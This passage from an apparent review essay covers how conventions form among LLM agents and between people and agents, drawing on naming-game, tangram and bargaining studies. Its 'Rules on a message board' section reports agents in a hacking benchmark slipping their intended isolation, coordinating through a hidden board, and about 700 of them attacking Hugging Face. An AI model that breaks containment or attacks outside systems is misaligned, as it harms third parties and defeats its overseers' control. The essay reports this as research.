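A player can also gain by being restless. In Yang and Wu (2025), *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, each player holds a belief about how the others behave and nearly always gives the best reply to it. From time to time the player tests the belief against what the others have actually done. If the belief fails the test, the player draws a new one at random. If it passes, the player may still draw a new one, with probability

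ξ^f(u)

where ξ is a small number, u is the payoff the player expects, and f is a function that rises with u. A player who expects little is therefore more likely to explore, and a player with a lower f explores more at any given payoff.

The player least satisfied with a convention is the most likely to break it up. As ξ shrinks, the players spend nearly all their time at the equilibrium where the least satisfied player is best off. If everyone has the same f, this is the equilibrium with the highest minimum payoff. In Game 1 with two players, that equilibrium is code, although equally likely errors lead to plain writing in larger groups.

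In Game 2 with one human and one agent, the two conventions tie because the worse-off player gets 1 in either case. A small difference in f between the players breaks the tie. If f(u) is u for the human and u − 0.1 for the agent, the lowest satisfaction is 0.9 under plain writing and 1 under code, so the long-run convention is code, the agent's favourite. If the human is harder to satisfy instead, the long-run convention is plain writing. Yang and Wu give a similar example with a couple choosing between opera and football.

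The theorem concerns the limit as ξ approaches zero, and a difference this small would matter little at realistic rates of exploration. If ξ is 0.01, the dissatisfied agent abandons plain writing only about 1.6 times as often as the dissatisfied human abandons code. If ξ is one in a million, the ratio is about 4, but the players hardly ever explore.

Players who explore when dissatisfied resemble those who deviate intentionally in Lim and Neary's experiment, except that they draw their new beliefs at random, without aiming for a particular outcome. Dissatisfaction also differs from the reactivity that hurts players in Young's model. A reactive player gives up a good convention because the other side made a few mistakes, while a player who is hard to satisfy gives up a bad one even though the other side is behaving as expected. An AI agent could easily do either, depending on whether it is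 instructed to accommodate unusual requests or to keep looking for a more efficient way to finish the job.

### The timescales on which AI agents learn

Context, stored memory and retraining change an AI agent's behaviour at very different speeds, and they can favour different sides.

**Within a conversation,** an LLM can change its format after a single message, while most people can't change their writing habits that quickly. If each starts with a different preferred format, the short-run Red King argument predicts that the LLM will give way. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) supports the idea that fast adaptation can help the other side. In the experiment, twenty people moved a mouse or touched a screen to make a bar as short as possible, while a hidden machine adjusted its own action to reduce a different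 quantity. When the machine adapted slowly, the two reached the Nash equilibrium. When it adapted fast, they reached the outcome people would choose if they could commit first and the machine had to follow, which gave people a shorter bar. The game had no competing conventions, so it tested the effect of speed but not the choice between formats.

**Between conversations,** Young's model fits better if the agent keeps a record and bases its choices on a large part of it. An agent that consults hundreds of past exchanges should be harder to shift to a new convention than a colleague who remembers the last few. An agent that relies on a note about its latest exchange is a short-memory player, however much text it has stored. The model doesn't cover cases where a long record shows one format and the person in the current conversation asks for another, though an agent that always follows the latest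 request has in effect a sample of one.

Between retrainings, the model's weights are fixed, so it brings the same habits to every new conversation. People who use it for months can adapt to those habits. The model's fixed habits look like a commitment that would favour the AI side if people couldn't get their way by asking, but the model adapts quickly within a conversation, so they often can. A user may get plain notes on request and then have to ask again in the next conversation. Whether the user keeps asking or gives up depends on how much effort each request takes, which none of these theoretical models includes. Experiments on mixed groups, discussed later, measure how long agents persist.

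**Retraining** is slow, but it can still steer the outcome. In another of Chasnov and colleagues' experiments, the machine followed a fixed rule for responding to people during each trial. It compared its own results under two slightly different rules, then moved towards the better one. Over repeated rounds, the outcome shifted to the machine's optimum at the expense of the 20 participants, even though they were still responding sensibly to what they saw. A developer who tries different defaults and keeps the one with the best score does much the same. Scoring by tokens saved may leave people reading compressed notes, while scoring by users' own ratings should find the format they prefer.

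The theory makes no single prediction for an agent that learns in all these ways at once. It also doesn't settle how long the starting point matters. Veller and colleagues estimated that in populations of 50, the starting point loses its influence after roughly 1,000 to 10,000 generations. When selection is strong, this time grows exponentially with population size. A developer might replace the model long before then, in which case the short-run results apply and the formats that people and agents happen to start with matter a great deal.

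## What AI agents settle on among themselves

Experiments on groups of only AI agents show which conventions they reach first, and how much of the result comes from tendencies the agents already had. Most of these experiments use the naming game, in which players try to use the same name for something without agreeing on one beforehand. Guilbeault and colleagues also had people play it.

### The naming game

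Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues described a minimal version in 2006, in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*. Every agent starts with an empty list of words for an object, and the game then repeats four steps:

1. Chance picks two agents, a speaker and a hearer.
2. The speaker uses a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
3. If the hearer doesn't have the word, it adds the word to its list.
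4. If the hearer already has the word, both agents delete all their other words.

Suppose agent A invents "blick" when it meets B, and agent C invents "toma" when it meets D. If B then uses "blick" with D, D has both words. If A later uses "blick" with D, both keep only that word, so D drops "toma". Each match like this removes competing words until the whole group uses one word, even though each agent sees only its own encounters.

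In the version for LLM agents, two players simultaneously choose from a fixed list of names and then see each other's choice. Each player gains 100 points if the names match and loses 50 if they don't. Every name in this coordination game has the same payoffs, so none is payoff-dominant or risk-dominant. With two names and 24 players, it takes 12 errors to leave either convention. If players gave best replies with equally likely errors, each name would become the convention half the time. If one name becomes the convention more often, the cause must be the agents' choice rule.

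### Consensus among 24 agents

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran this game with groups of 24 agents and ten single-letter names. Each agent's prompt contained the rules, a record of the agent's last five encounters, and a request for the next move of a player who wants as many points as possible. It included no information about the player belonging to a population. The software shuffled the list of letters for every player at every encounter. All agents in a group ran on the same model, either one of three Llama models or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

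Matches were rare at first, and several letters were about equally popular. Then one letter quickly took over. Groups running on any model except Llama 2, the oldest, had agreed on a letter by about round 15. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing among 26 letters also reached consensus.

Groups of agents settled on some letters far more often than others. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, which individual agents overwhelmingly picked on their own. When the list had ten letters and no A, agents running on Llama 2 and Claude showed no significant preference in their first choice, yet their groups still favoured particular letters.

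A simpler game with only the letters Q and M shows how this happens. Agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. In their second encounter, agents that had matched almost always kept their letter, and agents that had failed to match almost always took their partner's. The two letters were still about even. The difference appeared in the third encounter, among agents that had used a different letter each time and failed to match both times. These agents switched to M 85% of the time when their latest partner had used M, but switched to Q only 45% of the time when that partner had used Q. Overall, agents chose M 56% of the time in their third encounter. They therefore matched on M more often, and each match made them more likely to choose M again.

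Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that can emerge among agents with no individual bias, meaning only that an agent shows no bias in its first choice, when its memory is empty. Each agent still has the lopsided response to failure on its own, and a researcher can measure it by giving a single agent an invented history.

### Simulating thousands of agents

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), largely the same team, did this for every possible history. They used two words and a memory of five encounters, which gives 1,365 histories, including the empty one. For each history, they gave the model the usual prompt and read off its scores for the two words at the point in the answer where the name appears, then converted the scores to probabilities and stored them in a table.

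A simulated agent looks up its history in the table and draws a word using the probabilities stored there. This makes it possible to simulate a large population without calling the model again, and the results closely matched those from running the models directly. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) has since reused the tables to study agents connected in networks.

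Flint and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B on eleven word pairs, such as "man" and "woman", from earlier work on social bias in language models. They ran each combination 1,000 times with 24 agents and found that a group could depart from its members' first choices in three ways. The examples here occurred with both Llama and GPT-4o.

| Effect | Word pair | Agents' first choice | Groups of 24 |
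|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified preference | American, Mexican | Leans towards "Mexican" | Favour "Mexican" more strongly |
| Induced preference | White, African | Neutral | Favour "African" |
| Reversed preference | straight, gay | Leans towards "straight" | Favour "gay" |

The minimal naming game can produce only the first effect, because its agents' preferences don't depend on their history. Agents running on the four models made nearly the same first choices between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

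Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" 60% of the time with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and practically always with 1,000. Beyond some size, every run that reached consensus settled on the same word. That size was two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". Size can also change which word a group settles on. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" occurred only in groups of six or more.

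The results held when Flint and colleagues changed the payoffs, memory length and temperature. When agents could also exchange short justifications, groups of initially neutral agents still developed a preference that grew with group size. The reversals need more testing in that setting. All four models are well behind the best models of late 2026, and every simulated population consisted of copies of one model that could all interact with one another. We can therefore infer little from the exact thresholds about a current system that mixes several models.

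### Basins of attraction and rare errors

Group size matters because chance has less effect on the overall split in larger groups. If 24 neutral agents each pick one of two words, the share picking a given word typically differs from 50% by about 10 percentage points. With 1,000 agents, the difference is typically less than two points. An early lead in a small group can therefore spread before the agents' lopsided responses have much effect, whereas in a large group the early lead is too small to matter and those responses determine which word wins.

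For very large populations, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with an equation. Let x_k be the share of agents with history k, and let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent with history i has history k after meeting an agent with history j. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

The first term represents the agents that leave history k when they have another encounter, and the sum represents those that arrive at it. Consensus on either word is a fixed point, a state in which the shares stop changing. For most combinations of model and word pair, either only consensus on the winning word is stable, or consensus on each word is stable and the population starts in the winning word's basin of attraction.

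In Game 1, payoffs alone set the boundary between the basins at 2/3. Here the payoffs are the same for both words, so the model's responses determine the boundary. The population always starts at the same point, with every memory empty. The word whose basin contains that point wins, even if the other word's basin is larger.

The theory of rare errors concerns the long run, when the starting point no longer matters, whereas Flint and colleagues stopped each run at consensus or after 1,000 rounds. Both approaches predict a more certain outcome in larger groups, but for different reasons. In the theory, a larger group widens the gap between the number of errors needed to switch from one convention to the other and the number needed to switch back. In the simulations, chance matters less in the opening rounds when the group is larger. The two approaches could give different predictions for a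 word that wins from an empty memory but is easy to dislodge later. In a large population, the result from an empty memory would be the relevant one for a very long time.

LLM agents also break the assumption behind the error counts that a group keeps either convention until enough players err. In some simulated populations, consensus on the losing word was unstable, so a small disturbance was enough to start a drift away from it. Large Llama populations failed to settle on either word when choosing between "less" and "more" or between "old" and "young", although the payoffs rewarded only matching.

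After two matches on the same letter, the Llama 3.1 agents studied by Ashery and colleagues left M about 0.1% of the time and Q 1.1% of the time. This difference suggests why a convention might be unstable. Bergin and Lipman's model allows error rates to depend on the current convention. If players otherwise best-reply, leaving either letter would take 12 errors, so a difference like this would be enough to make M the long-run winner.

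### Agreement before any interaction

AI agents often agree with each other before they have interacted. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 301 people and 16 LLMs twelve open questions, including ones that asked for a city, a colour or a letter. One group of people only had to give a valid answer. A second group earned a bonus for matching a randomly chosen partner's answer, and a third earned one for giving a different answer. The LLMs received matching instructions for these three tasks, and each answered every question 50 times per task, with no memory of its other answers.

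| Task | Two people agree | Two copies of an LLM agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pick any answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% |

Two copies of an LLM agreed more often when merely picking than two people did when trying to match. Two different LLMs agreed 36% of the time when picking, so some of this similarity extends across models.

The incentive to match raised agreement by 14 percentage points for LLMs and 17 for people, so most of the LLMs' advantage was there without it. Asked for a positive number, LLMs picked 1 6% of the time when any answer would do, but 79% of the time when they had to match. In their written reasoning, they often discussed which answer another player would find obvious. The effect on agreement varied by model. Copies of Gemma 3 agreed 92% or 93% of the time on all three tasks, and one Claude model agreed with itself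 less often when trying to match (79%) than when any answer would do (89%).

Players who can randomise can easily differ, since two who chose letters completely at random would agree less than 4% of the time. LLMs differed more often when Ballestero and colleagues told them to list many answers and choose one at random, and when they raised the temperature, but people still did better. Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy, or a person, made little difference. Agents that need to divide up work may therefore choose the same tasks even when they know they are copies.

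The benchmark in which agents matched in all of their first twenty interactions raises the same issue. All 24 agents saw the ten names in the same order, and the software replaced any unreadable answer with the first name, so agreement on that name could have come from its position or from the name itself. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* describes a control in which each agent got its own shuffled list and the software replaced unreadable answers with random names. The five models that had agreed at once then took 75 to 129 interactions to establish a convention, up from 50, the earliest the software could register one. They still converged on the same name, so they shared a tendency to choose it wherever it stood in the list.

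Seven of the eight models in this control formed a convention in every run, and the eighth did so in two of three runs. All were at least about twice as fast as the minimal naming game, which took a median of 2,076 interactions. Small details of the set-up could still determine whether a convention formed. Agents running on Phi-3 reached one in 90% of runs when their persona was written as a sentence, but in none when it was a table with the same content.

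### Convention or common prior

Agreement that comes only from a common prior, a tendency every agent has before the first encounter, is not a convention in the sense used here. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg have made a related objection to the work of Ashery and colleagues, that the agents might be reproducing naming-game experiments from their training data. The benchmark provides some evidence against this, because whether a model could recognise an experiment from its instructions did not predict how it behaved.

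Agents relying only on a common prior would match as often in the first round as in the fifteenth. In the experiments of Ashery and colleagues, agents matched far more often as they gained experience, and they gave up letters that had failed. The winning letter also varied from run to run. These are signs of a convention forming, though some letters were more likely to win from the start. In the unshuffled benchmark, five models had nothing left to learn after the first encounter, so a common prior explains their agreement better.

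The large populations of Flint and colleagues are harder to classify. Their agents must interact to reach consensus, and each responds to what the others did, but a given model always ends up with the same word. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) considers a similar problem when it asks whether the names in such experiments count as norms. It requires that a norm could have turned out otherwise, and concludes that the names in Ashery and colleagues' experiments meet this condition only weakly because of the collective bias. On Lewis's account, it is enough that another name would have served equally well if everyone had used it. The word in a large population meets this condition, even though the population would never have reached the other word if its agents had started with empty memories.

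People also rely on shared associations to coordinate. When two people try to make the same choice between heads and tails, most choose heads. If its agents' memories are wiped, a group that settled on a name by chance may settle on a different one, while a group with a strong common prior will return to the old one. A convention that matches such a prior is also AI-favoured, regardless of its payoff. Experiments on mixed groups would need to test whether it lasts when people join the group.

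### Names that agents coin

Outside the naming game, agents can invent names instead of choosing from a list. *KoAGE* (2026) tested whether four agents would come to share a new Korean word for a concept, counting a session as a success if at least two of them reported the same label afterwards. Groups running on open-weight models succeeded in 0% to 60% of sessions, and the label was often only a descriptive phrase. In groups that combined GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and Solar Pro 4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Flash proposed 25 of the 31 names that caught on. Speaking first explains little of this, because the agent that proposed the winning name had opened the discussion in only eight sessions. When agents run on different models, a few of those models may supply most of the shared vocabulary.

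AI agents that name themselves in the wild often reuse the same words. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examines agents that wrote on shared pages under names such as Sector61ScoutJan12. The most common words in these names were "Open", "AI", "Agent" and "Research". If 20% of the last thirty names contained "Scout", about 20% of newcomers used it too.

The study reproduces this with a simple model in which a newcomer builds a name from three pieces. It copies each piece from one of the last thirty names with probability 1 − ε and invents a new piece with probability ε. If a piece makes up a share s of the recent pieces, the chance of using it next is (1 − ε)s. Popularity therefore gives a piece no advantage beyond its share, and every piece tends to fade as new ones appear. In a coordination game, by contrast, once enough players use a name, using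 it becomes the best reply for the others. The agents' vocabulary drifts, and the same model describes how human first names go in and out of fashion.

A community can also develop a common language without any of its members changing how they write. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) followed 42 online communities of AI agents for 18 weeks. In 23 of them, the language became more uniform. But in most communities, the agents active in at least ten of those weeks did not converge or diverged slightly. The communities became more uniform because of who joined and left. Someone who looked only at the average could easily mistake this uniformity for a convention.

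### Rules on a message board

The most detailed record of agents inventing conventions comes from a security incident. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a hacking benchmark and meant to keep them apart, but some found a way to leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face. Two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research studied the transcripts and counted more than 70,000 messages and files up to July 13 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

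Within hours, the agents had a standard message format. Each message began with "zz" and a word for its type, such as ASK, ANSWER, OFFER or IDEA, followed by the names of the sender and receiver and often an address for replies. The agents joined everything with underscores because they were writing their messages as directory names.

Personal mailboxes took longer to catch on. One agent created a mailbox on July 9 and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent found the main list too crowded and set up its own inbox, apparently without knowing about the first. It noted in its reasoning that this was not the existing convention. Minutes later, it wanted to write to a peer's inbox, but the peer had none, so it went back to the main list. The peer wrote to the new inbox about five hours after that. Later, another agent came across an inbox and created its own, which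 eventually held 124 entries.

A mailbox is useful as soon as one other agent writes to it, so mailboxes could spread one pair of agents at a time. The compressed format in Game 1 is harder to get started because a player has to use it with everyone.

The agents also developed rules for shared equipment. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and VETO to block a proposed action, and an "owner" was responsible for a resource. When one owner went silent, a teammate looked up how long agents had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and took over when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto on a riskier plan, received none, and went ahead. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys for signing their messages, though at least one acted on a signature without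 checking it.

Almost all of these terms are English words with roughly their usual meanings, so the agents probably drew on a vocabulary they already shared instead of inventing one. English also suits a board that strangers keep joining, for the same reason that plain notes are the safe choice in Game 1. The codes that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues observed under tight character limits had grammatical rules for forming new messages. Some models too weak to invent a code could still learn one, so an unreadable code could spread beyond the models able to create it.

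A person can work out much of a typical message on the board, but the record as a whole is not legible to people. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 files that the agents had split across more than a million entries. They decoded 4,489 of them and ran or inspected far fewer. In a thread reposted by the newsletter The Code, one of the investigators wrote that there were too many transcripts to analyze without relying heavily on AI tools. The agents they used for the analysis often missed key details, made mistakes or sounded overconfident.

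## What humans and AI agents settle on together

People come to a group with habits different from those AI agents share. To find out what people and agents settle on together, researchers mostly use reference games, in which one player describes a picture and another has to find it.

### Pairs describing pictures

The pictures are often tangrams, figures made from the same seven flat pieces. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of players the same ten tangrams. One player described a marked figure in writing, and the other tried to pick it out. Both then saw whether the choice was right, and they swapped roles for the next round. Each figure came up five times over 50 rounds. The AI player was GPT-5, and the 109 students who took part did not know whether their partner was a person.

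| Pair | Correct choices | Words per description | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81%, rising to 93% | 20, falling to 6 | 0.23, rising to 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56%, rising to 99% | 58, falling to 56 | About twice the human figure by the end |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54%, rising to about 70% | About 30 by the end | 0.23, rising to 0.30 |

Word overlap between two successive descriptions of the same figure is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

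Pairs of people and pairs of GPT-5 both formed conventions, but very different ones. In the human pairs, 68% of descriptions only compared the figure to something, such as an ice skater, while 5% did in the GPT-5 pairs. Most of GPT-5's other descriptions listed shapes or combined shapes with comparisons. The copies of GPT-5 often misunderstood each other at first, so a shared prior cannot fully explain their later success.

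The mixed pairs also improved, but they finished below where human pairs had started. People wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people, and when they proposed a short name for a figure, GPT-5 often did not adopt it. Players generally reused more of a description if it had worked the last time, but when GPT-5 described a figure to a person, an earlier success made no detectable difference.

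In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Mixed pairs then wrote messages about as short as those of human pairs, and GPT-5 began to reuse descriptions that had worked. Accuracy rose slightly, but accuracy and word overlap both remained well below the levels of human pairs. Yet two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions were brief and accurate. Jones and colleagues infer that partners need similar ways of interpreting the figures, which a prompt about style does not give them. The prompt also made the problem harder to notice, since 59% of participants took GPT-5 for a person, up from 12%.

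Mixed pairs also did badly in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026). One player described twelve baskets in order, and the other had to find them among sixteen. The players could chat freely and kept their roles for four rounds. Human pairs' accuracy rose from 80% to over 90%. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy began at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points per round. When a person described them to GPT-5.2, accuracy started lower than in any other kind of pair and didn't improve, although these pairs used the most words.

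Pairs of GPT-5.2 also got worse, dropping from 92% to 77%, whereas the pairs of GPT-5 had become almost perfect. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order in later rounds, which lowers the score even if the partner understands every word. The main experiment also ran GPT-5.2 with reasoning off. With reasoning on, pairs finished at 92% or 100%, though Zeng and colleagues ran each of these versions only once or twice.

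They also paired different models, again in only one or two runs each. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro ended at 50%, whichever model described the pictures. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ended at 8% or 63%, depending on which model described them. If these results hold up, the difficulty arises between any two players who interpret the pictures differently, not just between people and machines.

### Who adapts to whom

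In *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025), the LLM adapted more than its human partner did. Players first learned nonsense words such as "watopo" and "pikuku" for sets of coloured shapes. They then took turns naming a set so that their partner could pick it out from four, and they were free to change the words. The study had 15 pairs of humans, 15 pairs of Llama 3 70B models, and 15 pairs of one person and one Llama.

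In the final round, human pairs chose correctly 80% of the time. Mixed pairs were correct 66% of the time, the lowest of the three groups but far above the 25% expected from guessing. Llama pairs tended to use longer words and to give the same word to several things, so only 62% of their labels were unique, compared with 84% for human pairs. The mixed pairs' languages were closer to the human ones in word length, uniqueness and variety.

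Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the LLMs were more flexible than the people. They suggest that people may find it harder than LLMs do to work out from context what an ambiguous word means. If so, people's conventions prevailed partly because people could not have used the LLMs' language, as Carvalho's model of restricted options would predict.

In records of real conversations, the model also adapted more than the people did. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) studied conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in eight languages. It measured how much more likely each side was to use a word, or a type of word, when the other side had just used it. For common nouns in English, the increase was 44 percentage points for ChatGPT and 14 for its users, compared with 10 to 13 in conversations between people. ChatGPT therefore adapted about three times as much as its users, who adapted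 to it about as much as people adapt to one another.

Over longer periods, models also influence people's vocabulary. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model’s Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed more than 800,000 podcast episodes. After ChatGPT's release, words it favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common in unscripted speech. In an experiment with 496 people, a brief chat led participants to adopt a chatbot's words, and they kept using them after a distracting task. A model that adapts within a conversation can still have this influence, because it brings its usual vocabulary to the next one.

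None of these studies used a game in which the two sides prefer different outcomes. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) did, with GPT-4 and other models that are now old. If both players choose one option, the first gets 10 and the second gets 7. If both choose the other, these amounts are reversed, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. People often solve this game by taking turns. GPT-4 kept choosing the option that gave it 10 when it played against a program that alternated, so the two matched only half the time.

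GPT-4 could correctly predict the alternation from the fifth round but did not act on its prediction. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, it coordinated better, including with people. An LLM can therefore know a partner's convention without following it. Game 2 rules out taking turns because it holds each player to one format. If one human and one agent could alternate between plain and compressed notes in that game, they would average 2 and 1.5, whereas keeping to their own favourites would earn them nothing.

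### Consensus in groups of 24

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment whose groups are closest to the populations in the theory. Each group had 24 players, who described the same tangram for 40 rounds. In every round, the software paired the players at random. Each partner wrote one English sentence about the tangram, then saw the other's sentence and a similarity score.

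A small language model converted each sentence into a list of numbers, and the score was how closely the two lists matched, with a maximum of 1. Payment rose with the score, from a loss of 1 yuan to a gain of 2 yuan per round. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and had the same goal. The human players, recruited from Chinese universities, knew that some partners might be AI agents but not how many.

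Consensus strength is the average similarity between all pairs of players' sentences in the last round. Chen and colleagues also measured how far each player had moved towards the other side's average first description.

| AI agents | Humans | Share of agents | Consensus strength | Side that moved further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0% | 0.70 | |
| 3 | 21 | 12.5% | 0.75 | Agents, but not significantly |
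| 8 | 16 | 33.3% | 0.53 | Humans |
| 12 | 12 | 50% | 0.59 | Humans |
| 18 | 6 | 75% | 0.73 | Humans |

According to Chen and colleagues, a few AI agents help people agree on a human description, a moderate number disrupts agreement, and a large number restores it, but around the agents' description.

Each row of the table comes from a single group, so the pattern is much less certain than the reported significance tests suggest. Those tests treat the players in a group as separate observations, but the players had influenced one another for 40 rounds. Groups with identical settings can end up with different conventions in the naming game, so the rise from 0.70 to 0.75 could easily be a difference between two groups of people. The drop to 0.53 is harder to dismiss, but it also needs replication.

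The mix of pairs complicates the comparison further. A group of 24 contains 276 pairs, and with 18 agents, 153 of those pairs consist of two agents. If nobody ever adapted to the other side, and similarity was always 0.70 between two people, 0.85 between two agents and 0.40 between a person and an agent, the average would be 0.63 with three agents, 0.58 with eight or twelve, and 0.67 with 18. A permanently divided group would therefore also show a dip and a recovery. We need to look at what the people in the last group wrote to tell whether they joined a new convention.

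### From rabbits to triangles

Chen and colleagues compared the final descriptions from the group with three agents and the group with 18. Another LLM rated each description on three scales from 0 to 1, and two more models gave similar results.

| What the scale measures | 3 agents | 18 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the figure to a real thing | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Treats the figure as a whole | 0.69 | 0.35 |
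| Describes an action | 0.39 | 0.00 |

The lasting vocabulary included "rabbit" and "sit" with three agents, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" with 18. The wording also became less concrete, though the number of ideas per ten words hardly changed (5.4 and 5.3).

The six people in the last group changed how they wrote. The whole group averaged no more than 0.05 for comparisons, so even if all 18 agents scored zero, the people averaged at most 0.2. Nobody was describing an action any more. People had largely given up the kind of description that prevailed where they were the majority, and the group did not stay divided. Pairs of GPT-5 agents also preferred geometry, so that preference isn't peculiar to Qwen.

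To see who had supplied the final vocabulary, Chen and colleagues took the words used in each of the last five rounds and counted who had used them in the first three rounds after they appeared. They adjusted for the numbers of agents and humans, so a score of 50% means that both used the surviving words equally often per head in those early rounds. The eight agents in the second mixed group scored 60.7%, which means they used the words about one and a half times as often per head as the humans did. For a word with that score, agents would account for about 44% of the early uses while making up a third of the players.

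A second score does the same for ideas by sorting whole descriptions into clusters with similar meanings. The eight agents scored only about 36% on it, which is less than their share, although they contributed more than their share of the words. With 18 agents, the scores were about 79% for words and 100% for ideas. Wording may therefore be an early sign of AI influence, appearing when there are few enough agents that people still supply most of the ideas.

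### What gives agents their influence

Even before the first round, the agents' descriptions were much more alike than people's. To select their tangram, Chen and colleagues looked for figures that the same Qwen model described in moderately varied ways, with an average similarity of 0.65 to 0.70 between ten independent descriptions. The agents therefore started with roughly the same similarity that the group of 24 people reached after 40 rounds, which was 0.70.

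This could explain why people moved further than agents, even when people outnumbered agents two to one. If sixteen people see a rabbit, a dancer, a boat and so on, eight agents who write nearly the same sentence may be the largest bloc in the group. A player who wants to match as many partners as possible then has reason to move towards the agents' description. Some people may have started writing about triangles before they could agree with each other on an animal.

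The agents were also slower to change. Chen and colleagues measured adoption (how much a player's next sentence moved towards the partner's last one) and persistence (how similar a player's successive sentences were). In the first 20 rounds, people adopted more than agents. Both sides adopted less and persisted more in the second half, but the shift was over twice as large for people. Where agents were numerous, the outcome favoured the side that adapted less, consistent with the Red King effect.

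To test whether these tendencies matter, Chen and colleagues changed the eight agents in the group with 16 people. They told one set of agents to imitate their partners' phrasing and another to keep using their own phrasing. A third set ran on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the last column, a value below 1 means the agents contributed less to the ideas than to the words.

| Version of the eight agents | Consensus strength | Ideas score divided by words score |
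|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Told to imitate | No significant change | 0.34 |
| Told to keep their own phrasing | 0.48 | 1.30 |
| Smaller model | 0.73 | 0.46 |

Agents that kept their phrasing made it harder for the group to agree. They also had more influence on ideas relative to words, although this ratio could have risen partly because fewer of their words caught on. Imitation lowered the ratio but did not clearly help the group agree. This may be because an agent that copies its latest partner repeats whatever it saw last, so it doesn't move the group toward any one description.

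The smaller model's agents seem to have ended up close to the people's description, whether by imitation or for some other reason. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the model could not keep its expressions consistent, which left people free to converge among themselves. But 156 of the 276 pairs in that group include an agent, so the average would have been well below 0.73 if the agents had remained erratic. All of these agents came from one model family, and the change from 0.53 to 0.73 between two of its members suggests that the boundaries between the regimes depend heavily on the model.

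### Partners who seem to be AI

After the game, each person saw nine of their own exchanges and guessed whether the partner was a human or an AI system. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. People were more willing to adopt descriptions closer to their own or to the group's average. After adjusting for both kinds of similarity, they were about half a point less willing when they thought the partner was AI.

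This resistance reversed in the group with 18 agents, where people were 0.88 points more willing to adopt a description if they attributed it to an AI system. The reversal is based on very little data, from six people with nine exchanges each. Chen and colleagues interpret the reversal as conformity overcoming resistance.

A simpler explanation is that people follow the agents because it pays more. A person in that group meets an agent in 18 of every 23 rounds on average, so they earn more by writing as the agents do, whatever they think of AI or of the majority. A majority of AI agents may still sway people outside such a game. *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (2026) found that a united AI majority produced the fastest changes of opinion in informative tasks.

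The questionnaire can't show that believing a partner to be AI causes the resistance, because people may have guessed "AI" when they disliked a description. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) avoided this problem in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* by assigning the labels at random. In their game, three players divided 12 points, and any two could close a deal. All 2,234 players were people, but some were shown to the others as AI.

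In mixed groups, players labeled as AI earned about 18% less than those labeled as human. When a player labeled as human faced one opponent of each kind, the opening offer gave the "human" an average of 3.3 points and the "AI" 2.4. The earnings gap was nearly twice as large in groups where most players had the human label as in groups where most had the AI label, which fits the idea that resistance weakens when AI is in the majority. The gap did not clearly shrink over ten rounds with the same partners, so brief familiarity doesn't seem to remove it.

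People may need to know which contribution came from the AI system before they can discount it. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), players of a cooperation game saw only anonymous results for the whole group. Labelling one member as AI changed players' contributions by less than 5% of the amount they could give, if at all. In Chen and colleagues' game, people saw each partner's description, so they could resist those that sounded like AI, even without labels.

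### Efficiency, legibility and whose convention won

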